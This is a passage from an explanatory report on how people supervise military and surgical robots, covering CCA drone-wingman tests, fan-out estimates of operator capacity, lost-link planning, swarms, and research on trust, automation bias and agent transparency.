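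Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University, who helped engineer the suturing fixtures for curved needles, says that to keep patients safe, human-robot teams need shared situation awareness, clear communication of clinical intent, and patient-specific models that keep the robot's actions within protective boundaries. Virtual fixtures already largely meet the third condition in bone surgery, but not yet in soft tissue. The first two already apply to da Vinci teams that use no AI. For example, if the surgeon calls for a conversion while an instrument is holding a torn vein, the assistant has to know which instrument it is before removing any of them.

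## How does one person direct several military robots?

Robotic surgery occupies several people with one robot, but armed forces want one person to direct several robots. An operator can do this only by giving each robot a task and letting it work out its own movements. Steering a drone requires constantly watching its camera and correcting its course, so a second drone would need a second person.

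### From steering to assigning a task

Suppose that a fighter pilot wants an uncrewed jet to patrol an area. Under supervisory control, this takes four steps:

1. The pilot sends an order that contains the task and its limits, such as the area, the lowest permitted altitude and the time to leave.
2. Software on the jet checks the order against the remaining fuel, plans a route and converts the route into settings for the engine and control surfaces.
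3. The jet reports that it has accepted the order, then sends its position and progress.
4. The pilot compares the reports with what they wanted, and changes the limits or cancels the task if the two differ.

Orders of this kind demand much less of the radio link than steering does. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s covers 100 m during a half-second delay, so a person steering it over a slow link is always correcting a position the aircraft has already left. The same delay hardly matters for an order that will stand for ten minutes. In a test announced in May 2026, a pilot's orders reached an MQ-20 Avenger through a satellite in low orbit. The MQ-20 sent back its responses, location, altitude and velocity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*.

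Delegation also creates a new kind of error, because a jet can correctly carry out a task the pilot didn't intend. A bare acknowledgement shows the pilot only that the order arrived. If the jet sends back its planned route, the pilot can catch a misunderstanding before the jet acts on it, whereas position and velocity reveal it only once the jet is heading the wrong way. But a pilot with four jets has to check four routes, which takes attention.

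### Approval, veto and plays

A robot can plan its next action and then wait for the operator to approve it. Under management by exception, the robot instead announces the action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time.

The two arrangements fail differently when the operator is busy. Suppose one person checks five drones in turn for 30 seconds each, so each drone gets attention once every 150 seconds. If the drones need approval, one that finishes planning just after the operator has moved on waits two minutes. If the operator instead has 10 seconds to veto a plan, the drone acts on time, but the operator will look at it during that window only about 27% of the time, because the window has to open during the 30-second check or in the 10 seconds before it (40 seconds in 150). An alert could call the operator over, but this would interrupt work on another drone.

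Approval therefore suits actions that can wait and are hard to undo, while a veto suits actions where a delay does more harm than a mistake, such as a turn to avoid another aircraft. An operator can combine them, for instance by letting drones change their own routes unless the operator vetoes it, but requiring approval before any drone leaves its area. The U.S. Air Force emphasised human oversight of weapon release in its July 2026 missile test, but "oversight" could describe either arrangement. Weapons policy determines which one is required.

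Operators can save more time with plays, which are pre-planned sets of tasks for several machines that the operator calls by name, as a quarterback does in American football. In a play for searching a valley, one drone might fly along each side while a third stays high enough to relay their signals. The play would also set where each drone goes when its battery runs low. The operator supplies only the details that change, such as which valley to search and for how long. If briefing three drones separately takes 30 seconds each and calling the play takes 20 seconds, the operator saves 70 seconds. Because the operator has rehearsed the play, they also know roughly what each drone will do next.

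Plays save the operator time because people planned them before the mission, so that benefit disappears when no play fits the situation. The operator must then instruct each drone separately, probably at the busiest moment, or call a play that nearly fits and watch for the part that doesn't. A good interface would let the operator change one part of a play, such as the third drone's position, without rebuilding the rest.

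The Air Force also used a football comparison when it announced the October 2026 flight, calling the F-22 pilot an airborne "quarterback", as Stassis reported. It did not say that the pilot called plays in this sense, and the test had only one uncrewed jet, so there was no team to coordinate. In the May test, the pilot's tablet sent commands that drew on ready-made "skills" in the MQ-20's software, which follow a government standard called A-GRA, according to Airforce Technology. A shared standard should make it easier for one pilot to direct jets from different manufacturers.

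### What the CCA tests have shown

In four publicly reported tests, a fighter pilot directed an uncrewed jet:

| Test | Where the pilot was | Uncrewed jet | What the pilot directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | In an F-22 in flight | One MQ-20 | A mock mission |
| February 2026 | In an F-22 in flight | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvres, new waypoints, a patrol and simulated engagements |
| Announced in May 2026 | In an F-35 on the ground | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvres and changes of coordinates |
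| October 2026 | In an F-22 in flight | One YFQ-44A | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

None of these flights had one pilot directing several jets. ExecutiveGov states that the F-22 pilot in October 2026 directed only one YFQ-44A. That flight was still a step forward, because the YFQ-44A is one of the two aircraft the Air Force is buying for the CCA programme, while the MQ-20 only stands in for them.

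The October 2025 flight was the programme's first of its kind, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20 and the YFQ-42A, paid for it. The pilot used a tablet, and the companies that develop such tablets have doubts about them. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat* quotes Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who had flown with one and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while also thinking about where the other aircraft was and what it would do. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said that a touch screen might be the fastest way to start experimenting but might not be the final design. These remarks deserve more weight than manufacturers' usual statements because neither company gains from admitting that its interface is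 hard to use.

The May test avoided this difficulty because the F-35 never left the ground, so the pilot could give the MQ-20 full attention during its three-and-a-half-hour flight. The test showed that the tablet, the satellite link and the software worked together. Atwood's claim in the company's statement that it marked "the beginning of operational readiness" goes well beyond that, since a pilot in combat would also have to fly an aircraft.

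General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the October 2026 flight showed the advantage that such teams give American forces. Measuring that advantage would require comparing the team with an alternative, such as the same pilot alone or a second crewed fighter, and the Air Force has announced no such comparison. It also did not disclose what the simulated combat tasks were or whose autonomy software the jet used, as Airforce Technology noted.

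#### The missile launch from a YFQ-42A

In November 2026, seven months after a YFQ-42A crashed, one of these jets fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, that the target was digital. Rogoway (2026) writes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the Air Force had used earlier flights with inert weapons to check how the aircraft handled, whether data passed between it and the weapon, and whether it carried out its operator's commands precisely.

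The launch is good evidence that the jet can release a missile from inside its body, but it adds little about teamwork because Rogoway does not report where the operator was or which decisions the software made. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* says the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A were both due to fly in December 2026 in an exercise called Emerald Flag, which was to give the Air Force another chance to show them working alongside its existing aircraft.

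### How many robots can one person manage?

Researchers at Brigham Young University developed a simple estimate, which they called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. The estimate is:

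number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. One operator can then direct an estimated 120/30 + 1 = 5 robots. The operator attends to the first robot from 0 to 30 seconds, the second from 30 to 60, and so on, finishing with the fifth at 150 seconds, when the first needs attention again. The "plus one" counts the robot that the operator is attending to while the others work alone.

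Five robots is the upper limit, because this example assumes that the operator never rests and that the robots need attention strictly in turn. One robot that needs 40 seconds instead of 30 delays all the others, because the schedule has no slack.

The two times are also hard to measure. Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. A drone can search open sea unattended for much longer than a ground vehicle can drive through a town. Interaction time includes thinking, which an observer can't see. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could operate, then calculated the interaction effort from the two. If each instruction keeps a robot active for 150 seconds and a person can keep five robots going, each instruction must take about 30 seconds of the person's time.

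#### Waiting and lost awareness

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the estimate had to include the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help. They added these waits to the divisor:

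number of robots = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding 30 seconds of waiting lowers the earlier estimate from five robots to 120/(30 + 30) + 1 = 3, even though the robots are just as capable as before.

Waiting time grows with the number of robots, so a designer cannot simply look it up, which makes simulation useful. If three drones need help at once and each takes 30 seconds, the last one waits for a minute. Adding a sixth drone makes such clashes more common and lengthens the waits of the first five. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of identical drones doing independent tasks, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones one person could direct by up to 67%, which would turn a prediction of 12 into four. Loss of situation awareness was the largest cause of waiting.

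When the operator had only a veto, waits caused by lost awareness still lowered the predicted number of drones one person could direct by 36%, from 12 to between seven and eight in the same example. A veto should shorten the queue, because the drones can act without approval. But the operator still has to notice the one drone whose plan is wrong, and has less reason to look at each drone than when every action needs approval.

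#### Tests of the estimate

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treated neglect tolerance as depending on both the robot's autonomy and the design of its interface. This makes it possible to test the robot and interface together with one user before building a team. *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, by Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, used measurements of neglect tolerance and interface efficiency to predict a team's performance, then compared the prediction with the results of a user who guided three robots to explore an area and find goals. This is a useful test of the method, but it doesn't show whether the method still works for ten robots.

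More recent work suggests that the older estimates are too high. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) attributes this to variables that mix up what the robot can do with what the person does. For example, a robot's neglect time may be 120 seconds if it is judged by how long the robot can work alone, but an operator who doubts the robot may return after 60. The estimate then falls from 5 robots to 60/30 + 1 = 3. An operator who overestimates the robot returns late and finds it idle or in trouble. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on how many robots one person can direct, and the operator's trust affects how close the team comes to that limit.

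The estimate also assumes that the robots are far from the operator and work on independent tasks (Crandall and Cummings, 2007). This assumption is doubtful for fighter pilots, because uncrewed jets that accompany a fighter depend on each other and on the fighter. If one turns back, the pilot may have to change what the others are doing, so a single problem can require several interactions.

The pilot also has to fly. In the example with five robots, each robot takes up 20% of the operator's time, so a pilot who can spare half of their attention from flying could manage two, and one who can spare a fifth could manage one.

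#### Plans for 500 aircraft

As far as public statements show, the Air Force based the planned size of its CCA fleet on a starting ratio rather than a calculation like this. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, took at least two CCAs per fighter and applied that to a planned 300 F-35s and 200 next-generation fighters, for a total of 1,000. Janes' *Aiming high* quotes him calling the number "somewhat arbitrary" and saying that the final ratio would depend on what the technology could support. *AFA 2024* (Rosenberg, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the service was considering operations with more CCAs than it had first disclosed.

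The schedule has also changed. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026) reported that budget testimony in April 2026 called for more than 150 aircraft before fiscal year 2031. The later target is 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, within an eventual fleet of 1,000. That target does not determine how many aircraft each pilot will direct, which affects the budget. Directing 500 jets in the air would take 250 pilots at two jets each, or 125 at four each. Operators on the ground or in larger aircraft could take over some of the work, but the jets would then depend more on long-range links.

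### What a robot does when the link fails

When the link fails, the operator can no longer correct the robot or see what it is doing. The robot needs instructions for this situation before it sets out. For an aircraft, a typical set would cover the following:

1. How many seconds without a valid message count as a lost link.
2. Which other radio or satellite connection to try, and whether to climb for better reception.
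3. Whether to continue the task, and for how long.
4. Where to go if the link does not return, and where to land if it never does.
5. What to do when the link comes back.

The number of seconds in the first item is a compromise. An aircraft can lose contact briefly when its wing blocks the antenna in a turn, so a limit of two seconds would make it abandon tasks needlessly. With a limit of 60 seconds, a jet flying at 200 m/s covers 12 km on orders that the pilot can no longer change. The F-22's planned radio silence complicates the choice, because the uncrewed jet will treat the silence as a failed link unless it is programmed with the times when messages are due.

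Once the link becomes unreliable, the pilot and the jet cannot be certain that they agree on what the jet will do. Suppose the pilot orders the jet to return and receives no reply. Either the order was lost and the jet is still on its task, or the reply was lost and the jet is on its way back. Further confirmations don't remove the uncertainty, because the last message can always be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can solve it.

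The pilot can plan around a jet that has lost contact if they know what it will do by default. For example, the agreed default might be to fly to a particular point after 30 seconds of silence and circle there. Without a default, after one minute of silence the pilot knows only that the jet is within 12 km of its last reported position. Other people, including air traffic controllers and the crews of nearby aircraft, also need to know the default.

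Jamming can cut off all of an operator's robots at once. If they all follow an instruction to return to the same point, they may collide, so each needs its own altitude or waiting place. When the link returns, they all need the operator's attention at the same time. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each of five drones, the last one waits two minutes. An order sent before the interruption may also arrive minutes later, when it no longer makes sense, so orders should carry an expiry time, and each robot should report its state before resuming a task.

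A surgical robot usually has a simpler default, which is to stop. A ground vehicle can also stop, but it may then block a road or strand whatever it was carrying.

The war in Ukraine has made lost links an everyday problem. Both sides jam radio signals heavily, and both fly some small drones on a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and is immune to radio jamming. The cable preserves the link, but one person still steers each drone, so this method avoids delegating control to the drone. Many of the ground robots that carry supplies and wounded soldiers there also have a person steering them remotely. So far, experience from Ukraine is stronger evidence for planning what robots should do when they lose their link than for any particular number of robots per operator.

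### Directing a group instead of its members

An operator can partly avoid the limits of fan-out by treating many robots as one. The simplest example on land is a convoy in which a person drives the first truck and uncrewed trucks follow its path. As long as the road is clear, adding followers hardly changes the driver's effort. But if another vehicle cuts into the line or a follower gets stuck in mud, the driver has a separate problem behind them that they may not be able to see.

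A swarm extends this idea to robots that coordinate with each other. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article on the website of the Australian Army's research centre, uses the example of drones that map a large area. The operator gives the swarm the area, and each drone photographs its own part. The article distinguishes two designs. In one, each drone has a fixed task, so if a drone drops out, its part of the map stays blank. In a "self-healing" swarm, the remaining drones divide the missing part among themselves. If ten drones were mapping 10 km² each and one failed, the other nine would each map about 11.1 km².

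Self-healing saves the operator from reassigning work, but it makes individual drones harder to predict. The swarm's overall behaviour emerges from many local exchanges between neighbouring drones rather than from explicit instructions in the program. An operator who sees one drone leave its area cannot tell by watching it alone whether it is filling a gap or malfunctioning. A display of the whole group's coverage would make this clearer than ten separate video feeds.

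Influencing a swarm is also less direct than ordering a single jet to turn. The operator can change the area or the goal for the whole swarm. According to the Australian article, Walker and colleagues proposed instead that a person guide a few selected leaders, whose movements draw the rest towards the common goal. The operator then has fewer robots to direct, but the choice of leaders is important because one with a faulty position estimate could take its followers to the wrong place.

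The fan-out estimate does not apply directly to the members of a swarm, because they do not work independently, but it can apply to whole swarms. If each swarm can work for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can manage at most five swarms, whether each contains ten drones or fifty. Keeping the interaction time at 30 seconds is hard as the swarms grow, especially if the operator has to supervise individual drones to find and correct a faulty one.

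The Australian Army is preparing for a more complicated mix of swarms, other robots and people, in the air and on land, through a project called hyper-teaming. The robots search an area together, report what they find and sometimes advance with the soldiers. People decide the order of movement, how to communicate and what to watch first, but the robots may depart from the plan within set limits when conditions change.

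Soldiers working with different kinds of robots have to settle who communicates with whom, when and in what form, whereas identical drones in a swarm exchange messages in one format without human help. An error can also spread through a mixed team. If a drone wrongly reports that a road is clear, a ground vehicle may act on the report and the soldiers behind it may follow. Checking the report first would prevent this, but *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* warns that checks that take only seconds or minutes can hinder an operation when conditions are changing fast. The team therefore has to decide before it sets out which reports are critical to safety and must be checked, and which ones a robot may act on immediately.

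## What makes operators rely on military robots too much or too little?

An operator who directs several robots has to accept some of what they report or propose without checking it. Operators rely on a robot too much when they go along with its mistakes, and too little when they reject good advice or redo work it has done properly. The same group of people can make both errors in one task, so simply persuading operators to trust robots more would probably reduce one error and increase the other.

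### Trust and reliance

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) follows the researchers Lee and See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that follows, such as accepting a drone's route without checking it or leaving the drone alone for two minutes.

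How much an operator relies on a robot can differ from how much they trust it. An overloaded operator may accept a plan from a robot they distrust because they have no time to make a better one. Another may trust a robot but still check everything it does because they will be held responsible for any mistake. A questionnaire about trust would give a misleading picture of how much either operator relies on the robot. People also interpret the questions differently. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite research in which participants defined the same words differently and found some survey questions ambiguous.

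Measuring behaviour is better, but a single acceptance rate can also mislead. Suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. An operator who rejects ten at random accepts the robot's advice exactly as often as it is right, but on average catches only one error and rejects nine good recommendations. Trust is calibrated when the operator's reliance matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand, so the operator has to reject the ten that are wrong. Experimenters therefore need to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

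### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead an operator to act on wrong advice, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when they fired on friendly aircraft that their system had classified as missiles. It can also lead an operator to miss something because the machine did not flag it. Writing about the control of uncrewed combat aircraft, Prabhala, Gallimore and Narayanan describe the corresponding machine failures, in which the machine gives inaccurate output or no signal at all.

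A missing signal is harder to catch than a false one because it leaves the operator nothing to check. For example, if software marks vehicles in a drone's video, the operator can check each mark in a few seconds. To find a vehicle the software missed, the operator has to search the whole picture, which is the work the software was meant to save.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency*, a 2017 US Army Research Laboratory report by Wright, Chen and colleagues, lists conditions that encourage operators to trust automation too much, including inexperience, a high workload and a consistently reliable system. The last condition is a problem for designers, because each improvement in reliability gives operators less reason to look for errors and less practice at finding them.

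### Following a robot that had already failed

People may still rely on a robot after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had each participant follow a guide robot in ordinary conditions, and the robot navigated poorly for half of them. Minutes later, the experimenters set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants chose to follow the robot's directions. In further tests, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

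Only 13 of the 26 participants had seen the robot perform poorly, so the result does not show that everyone would follow a faulty robot. Even if one in five people would refuse, all the people in a group of 13 would follow the robot about one time in 18.

The experiment also measured reliance but not its cause. Wagner (2024), one of the experimenters, concludes in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations. Some participants may instead have assumed that whoever ran the building had put the robot there for emergencies, or that following it was part of the experiment. The remedy depends on the cause, because better information about the robot's reliability won't help someone who follows it for lack of any other guidance.

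Georgia Tech lists the Air Force Office of Scientific Research among the study's funders, but the participants followed one robot through a building, whereas a military operator supervises several from a distance and has other sources of information.

### What a robot shows its operator

One way to improve reliance is to show operators more about how the robot reaches its decisions. Agent transparency is what a robot shows about its goal, its reasoning, its expected result and its uncertainty. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided this information into three levels, modelled on the three parts of situation awareness. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes them. A drone searching for a missing vehicle could provide each level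 as follows:

- Level 1 is what the robot is doing and intends to do. The drone displays that it plans to leave the river and search the eastern road.
- Level 2 is its reasoning. Fog over the river is blocking its camera.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is. The drone expects to finish the road in 12 minutes, but has no recent information about the weather there.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested how such information affects reliance. Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software proposed two plans and recommended one, which the participant could accept or reject in favour of the other. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

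Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans. Another added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third also showed what the software was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect speed. The acceptance and rejection rates in the table are those Bhaskara reports, except the rates for the plans-only display, which are calculated from the reported gains. The last column combines the rates for five right and three wrong recommendations.

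| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right choices in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

A person who accepted every recommendation would have been right five times in eight. With the plainest display, participants did only slightly better. Seeing the reasons for a recommendation helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice. Seeing the uncertainty helped them mainly to reject bad advice, probably because it drew attention to gaps in the software's information. Even with the fullest display, participants accepted 19% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 11% of the right ones.

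Unlike earlier researchers, Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time as they added information. But their participants did most of their monitoring before each decision, so they could focus on the display when deciding, whereas a fighter pilot would have to read the same information while flying.

### When more information did not help

The convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues show that one extra line of text can undo the benefit of an explanation. In the first experiment, 60 participants each guided a crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from their commander. An assistant program called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three half-hour missions, and six of them were wrong. The experimenters measured over-reliance by counting how many wrong suggestions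 each participant accepted.

One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. According to Bhaskara, the second group accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than either of the other groups. It did not reject significantly more of the right ones, so the explanation reduced over-reliance without measurably increasing under-reliance.

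Showing the age of the report probably did harm because participants couldn't tell what it implied. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and the display didn't let them check. Wright and colleagues describe such information as ambiguous and found that it encouraged complacency.

An army that chose between these displays by asking operators which one they trusted or liked would have rejected the one that worked best. The group that saw the reason alone accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, but it also reported the lowest trust, and participants rated its display as less usable than the other two. Trust was significantly higher in the group that also saw the age of the report, although the differences across all three groups were not significant overall.

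Accepting a wrong suggestion had little apparent downside in this experiment, because participants were told that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily people accept an unnecessary detour than of whether they would follow a robot into danger.

In the second experiment, participants could see hazards on both routes instead of only on the current one. The reasons now had little effect on complacency, perhaps because they added less to what the map already showed. Differences between individuals mattered more. This suggests that independent information about the situation can sometimes replace an explanation, and it also lets operators check the robot.

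Results from other experiments differ on the effects of showing a robot's uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues, whose work Bhaskara reviews, asked people to monitor a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers. Showing the outcomes the robot expected helped people understand its reasoning and predict what would happen. When the display also showed uncertainty, people no longer did significantly better than with less information. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found that transparency increased trust up to a point, but adding uncertainty did not increase it further.

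These results don't necessarily contradict the vehicle-planning experiment, because a display can help people reject bad advice without making them trust the robot more. The displays also differed in how they showed a prediction's uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues used semi-opaque blocks, while Mercado and colleagues also stated it in words. "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" is easier to act on than a faint block, because the operator knows what to check. Nobody has established that this explains the different results, but it is a good reason to test a display's wording and graphics as well as how much information it shows.

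Most of these experiments also involved software that made a recommendation and waited for the operator to respond. An explanation may be less useful when the machine acts by itself. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, a study of people operating an industrial plant, found benefits from transparency in two experiments where the automation controlled individual components. A third experiment, in which automation took over whole procedures, did not reproduce them. An uncrewed jet under supervisory control is more like the third case, because it may turn before the pilot has finished reading the explanation.

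### Number of vehicles, reliability and consent

In a 2002 experiment, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had twelve people direct one, two or four simulated drones that were searching for targets. The participants worked by hand, by approving the software's decisions or by vetoing them. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others, and nobody told them which they had.

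Approval gave some clear performance advantages over manual control and the veto. With a veto, operators have less reason to look at each drone, which may explain part of the difference. The effects on workload, situation awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the advice, so the experiment did not identify one form of consent that was best in every respect. It had only twelve participants, so it is also weak evidence about how a drop in reliability from 100% to 95% affects operators.

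Requiring operator approval may lose its advantage when operators have too many recommendations to consider. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013) explains that operators need to work closely with the automation because it is brittle, but that this work can overload them. If the software proposes a new plan every 30 seconds and a proper check takes 20, the operator has ten seconds left for everything else. Approving plans without checking them then becomes the easiest way to keep up, and the operator's approval no longer protects against a wrong plan.

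*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) cites an estimate that one person can manage about four or five highly automated vehicles. That many may be workable when the vehicles are reliable, but operators could still accept too many mistaken recommendations if they come too quickly to check.

### Pilots and uncrewed jets

A common concern is that fighter pilots will rely too little on uncrewed jets. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, argued in a 2022 report that pilots might not fully trust drone wingmen unless the Air Force prepared for teamwork from the start. She wanted operators involved early in development and pilots able to keep control of the drones in a rapidly changing battle (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). Her argument is informed opinion, not a measurement of what pilots do.

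The Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, has tried to measure pilots' trust by recording their physical responses in an instrumented jet trainer. These responses are hard to interpret because a faster heartbeat could come from distrust or from the strain of a hard turn. Public accounts of the CCA flights do not report how often the pilots checked the uncrewed jet, overrode it or failed to notice an error.

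Such counts would be more useful than a general trust score. For example, a pilot might rely on the jet to hold a patrol but take control whenever another aircraft comes close. Whether that is too little reliance depends on how well the jet avoids other aircraft, so the Air Force would have to measure both the pilot's behaviour and the jet's reliability on the same task.

### Repairing trust or keeping it sufficient

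Much research is about how a robot can regain trust after an error, whether by apologising, denying responsibility, explaining what happened or promising to do better. Kalluri cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which none of these strategies fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after it had violated their trust three times.

Fully restoring an operator's trust after an error is not always desirable. Suppose a drone mistakes a civilian truck for a military one because of fog. If an apology restores the operator's trust completely, the operator may rely on the drone in fog again and repeat the mistake. An explanation that fog caused the error could lead the operator to check the drone's identifications in fog and keep relying on them in clear weather. The operator might trust the drone less on average than before the error, but would rely on it more appropriately.

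Webb and Hunt propose a different aim, trust satisficing. The team keeps trust at a level that is good enough for the current task, and accepts that this level will change during a mission. Before the mission, people agree on which tasks the robot may do by itself and when control should shift to a person. During the mission, the system estimates their trust and can try to build it when there is too little, reduce it when the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, or give people more control so that less trust is needed.

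People may trust a robot to watch a building. If a civilian then needs help to escape, the robot has to abandon either its task or the civilian. Webb and Hunt propose that the robot pass that decision to a person. The team can then keep using the robot even if no one trusts its moral judgement.

This is a better aim than repair alone because more trust is not always an improvement, but it requires measuring trust during the mission. Webb and Hunt suggest indirect signs such as gaze and how closely people and robots synchronise their movements. These signs can be ambiguous, since an operator who keeps looking at a robot may distrust it or may be waiting for its report. The system also needs an estimate of the robot's current reliability, or it may classify dangerous overtrust as successful teamwork. Their proposal is a framework, and experiments have not yet shown that teams using it rely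 on robots more appropriately.

Two simulations illustrate the risks, although neither had human participants. Kalluri's model simulated people and robots working in teams of two to ten. Trust was highest (73.2) in a scenario with an unreliable robot, where the teams completed only 33.4% of their tasks, and lowest (38.2) in the scenario with the highest productivity. A system that tried only to keep trust above a minimum would not have detected a problem with the unreliable robot.

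High trust and poor performance can occur together in the model, but it does not show how often they do in real teams. Its results matched published ranges for only four of the eight factors tested. The paper also says that the meta-analysis it uses as a benchmark covers 69 studies in one place and 142 in another, which is a reason to check the benchmark before relying on the model.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planner and an AI program assessing whether a strike would be proportionate. The program's authority changed according to this rule:

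change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust was 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35. The terms for shared awareness and uncertainty cancel out (0.0875 − 0.0875), so the initial increase of 0.18 comes entirely from trust. The program's authority rose gradually during the first 30 simulated minutes. Trust then collapsed, and the program's authority fell abruptly.

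Real trust may not follow such equations, but the simulation suggests a problem for any team that ties a robot's autonomy to its operator's trust. If the operator suddenly lost trust, work would return to them all at once, probably just after something had gone wrong. Limiting how quickly authority can change would spread out the work but leave a distrusted robot in control for longer. A safer compromise for a drone might be to circle while the operator takes over its tasks one by one.

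### Students at a desktop and crews under threat

The participants in the first convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues were 18 to 32 years old, with an average age of 21. They signed up through a university recruitment system also open to local residents, trained for about an hour and a half, and earned $15 an hour or course credit. The experimenters dismissed three other people who fell asleep. Boredom is a realistic part of supervising robots, but these participants had nothing to fear from a wrong decision.

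Experience should help trained crews recognise a bad recommendation, and they know that a mistake may kill someone. But months of work with a reliable system can make them complacent, and an attack leaves less time to check the system's advice. In the evacuation study, which used smoke and alarms to create urgency, everyone followed the robot, but the participants had no training for the task. Bhaskara suggested future research on how time pressure and extra workload affect the benefits of transparency.

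The comparisons between displays probably apply to trained crews better than the error rates do. If students misunderstand an ambiguous line of text, crews may misunderstand it too, and testing the text with students takes few resources. But students accepted 19% of wrong recommendations when the software erred in three missions out of eight, and we can't predict from that how often a crew will accept them when errors are rare.

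Testing rare errors takes much longer. If a robot is wrong once in 100 recommendations and a crew receives 20 in a session, experimenters will see one error every five sessions on average, so they would need about 150 sessions to observe 30 errors. They can save time by making the robot fail more often, but frequent failures give the crew good reason to stay alert.

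## Why does shared control fail?

Shared control can fail even when the operator relies on the robot exactly as much as its reliability justifies. The controller may be set to a different goal from the operator's. The operator may misunderstand which mode the robot is in, take over too late, act on outdated information, have lost the skill to continue by hand, or assume that someone else is in charge. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, making the robot more independent reduces the effect of a slow radio link, but the operator then gets less practice and knows less about the situation when they have to take over.

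### Conflicting goals

A controller works towards a goal that its designer programmed or its software inferred. If the person has a different goal, the two can act against each other even when each is working correctly. In the earlier example of blended commands, the tool moved backwards while the surgeon's hand moved forwards.

Milder conflicts are common in experiments with robotic assistants. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, most by guiding the camera. It identifies matching the robot's behaviour to the surgeon's preferences as a challenge in 20 of them. These preferences vary with training, experience and the operation. While suturing, one surgeon may want a close view of the needle and another may want to see the tissue around it. The studies are better evidence that such conflicts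 are frequent than that they are dangerous, because most used artificial models and none used patients.

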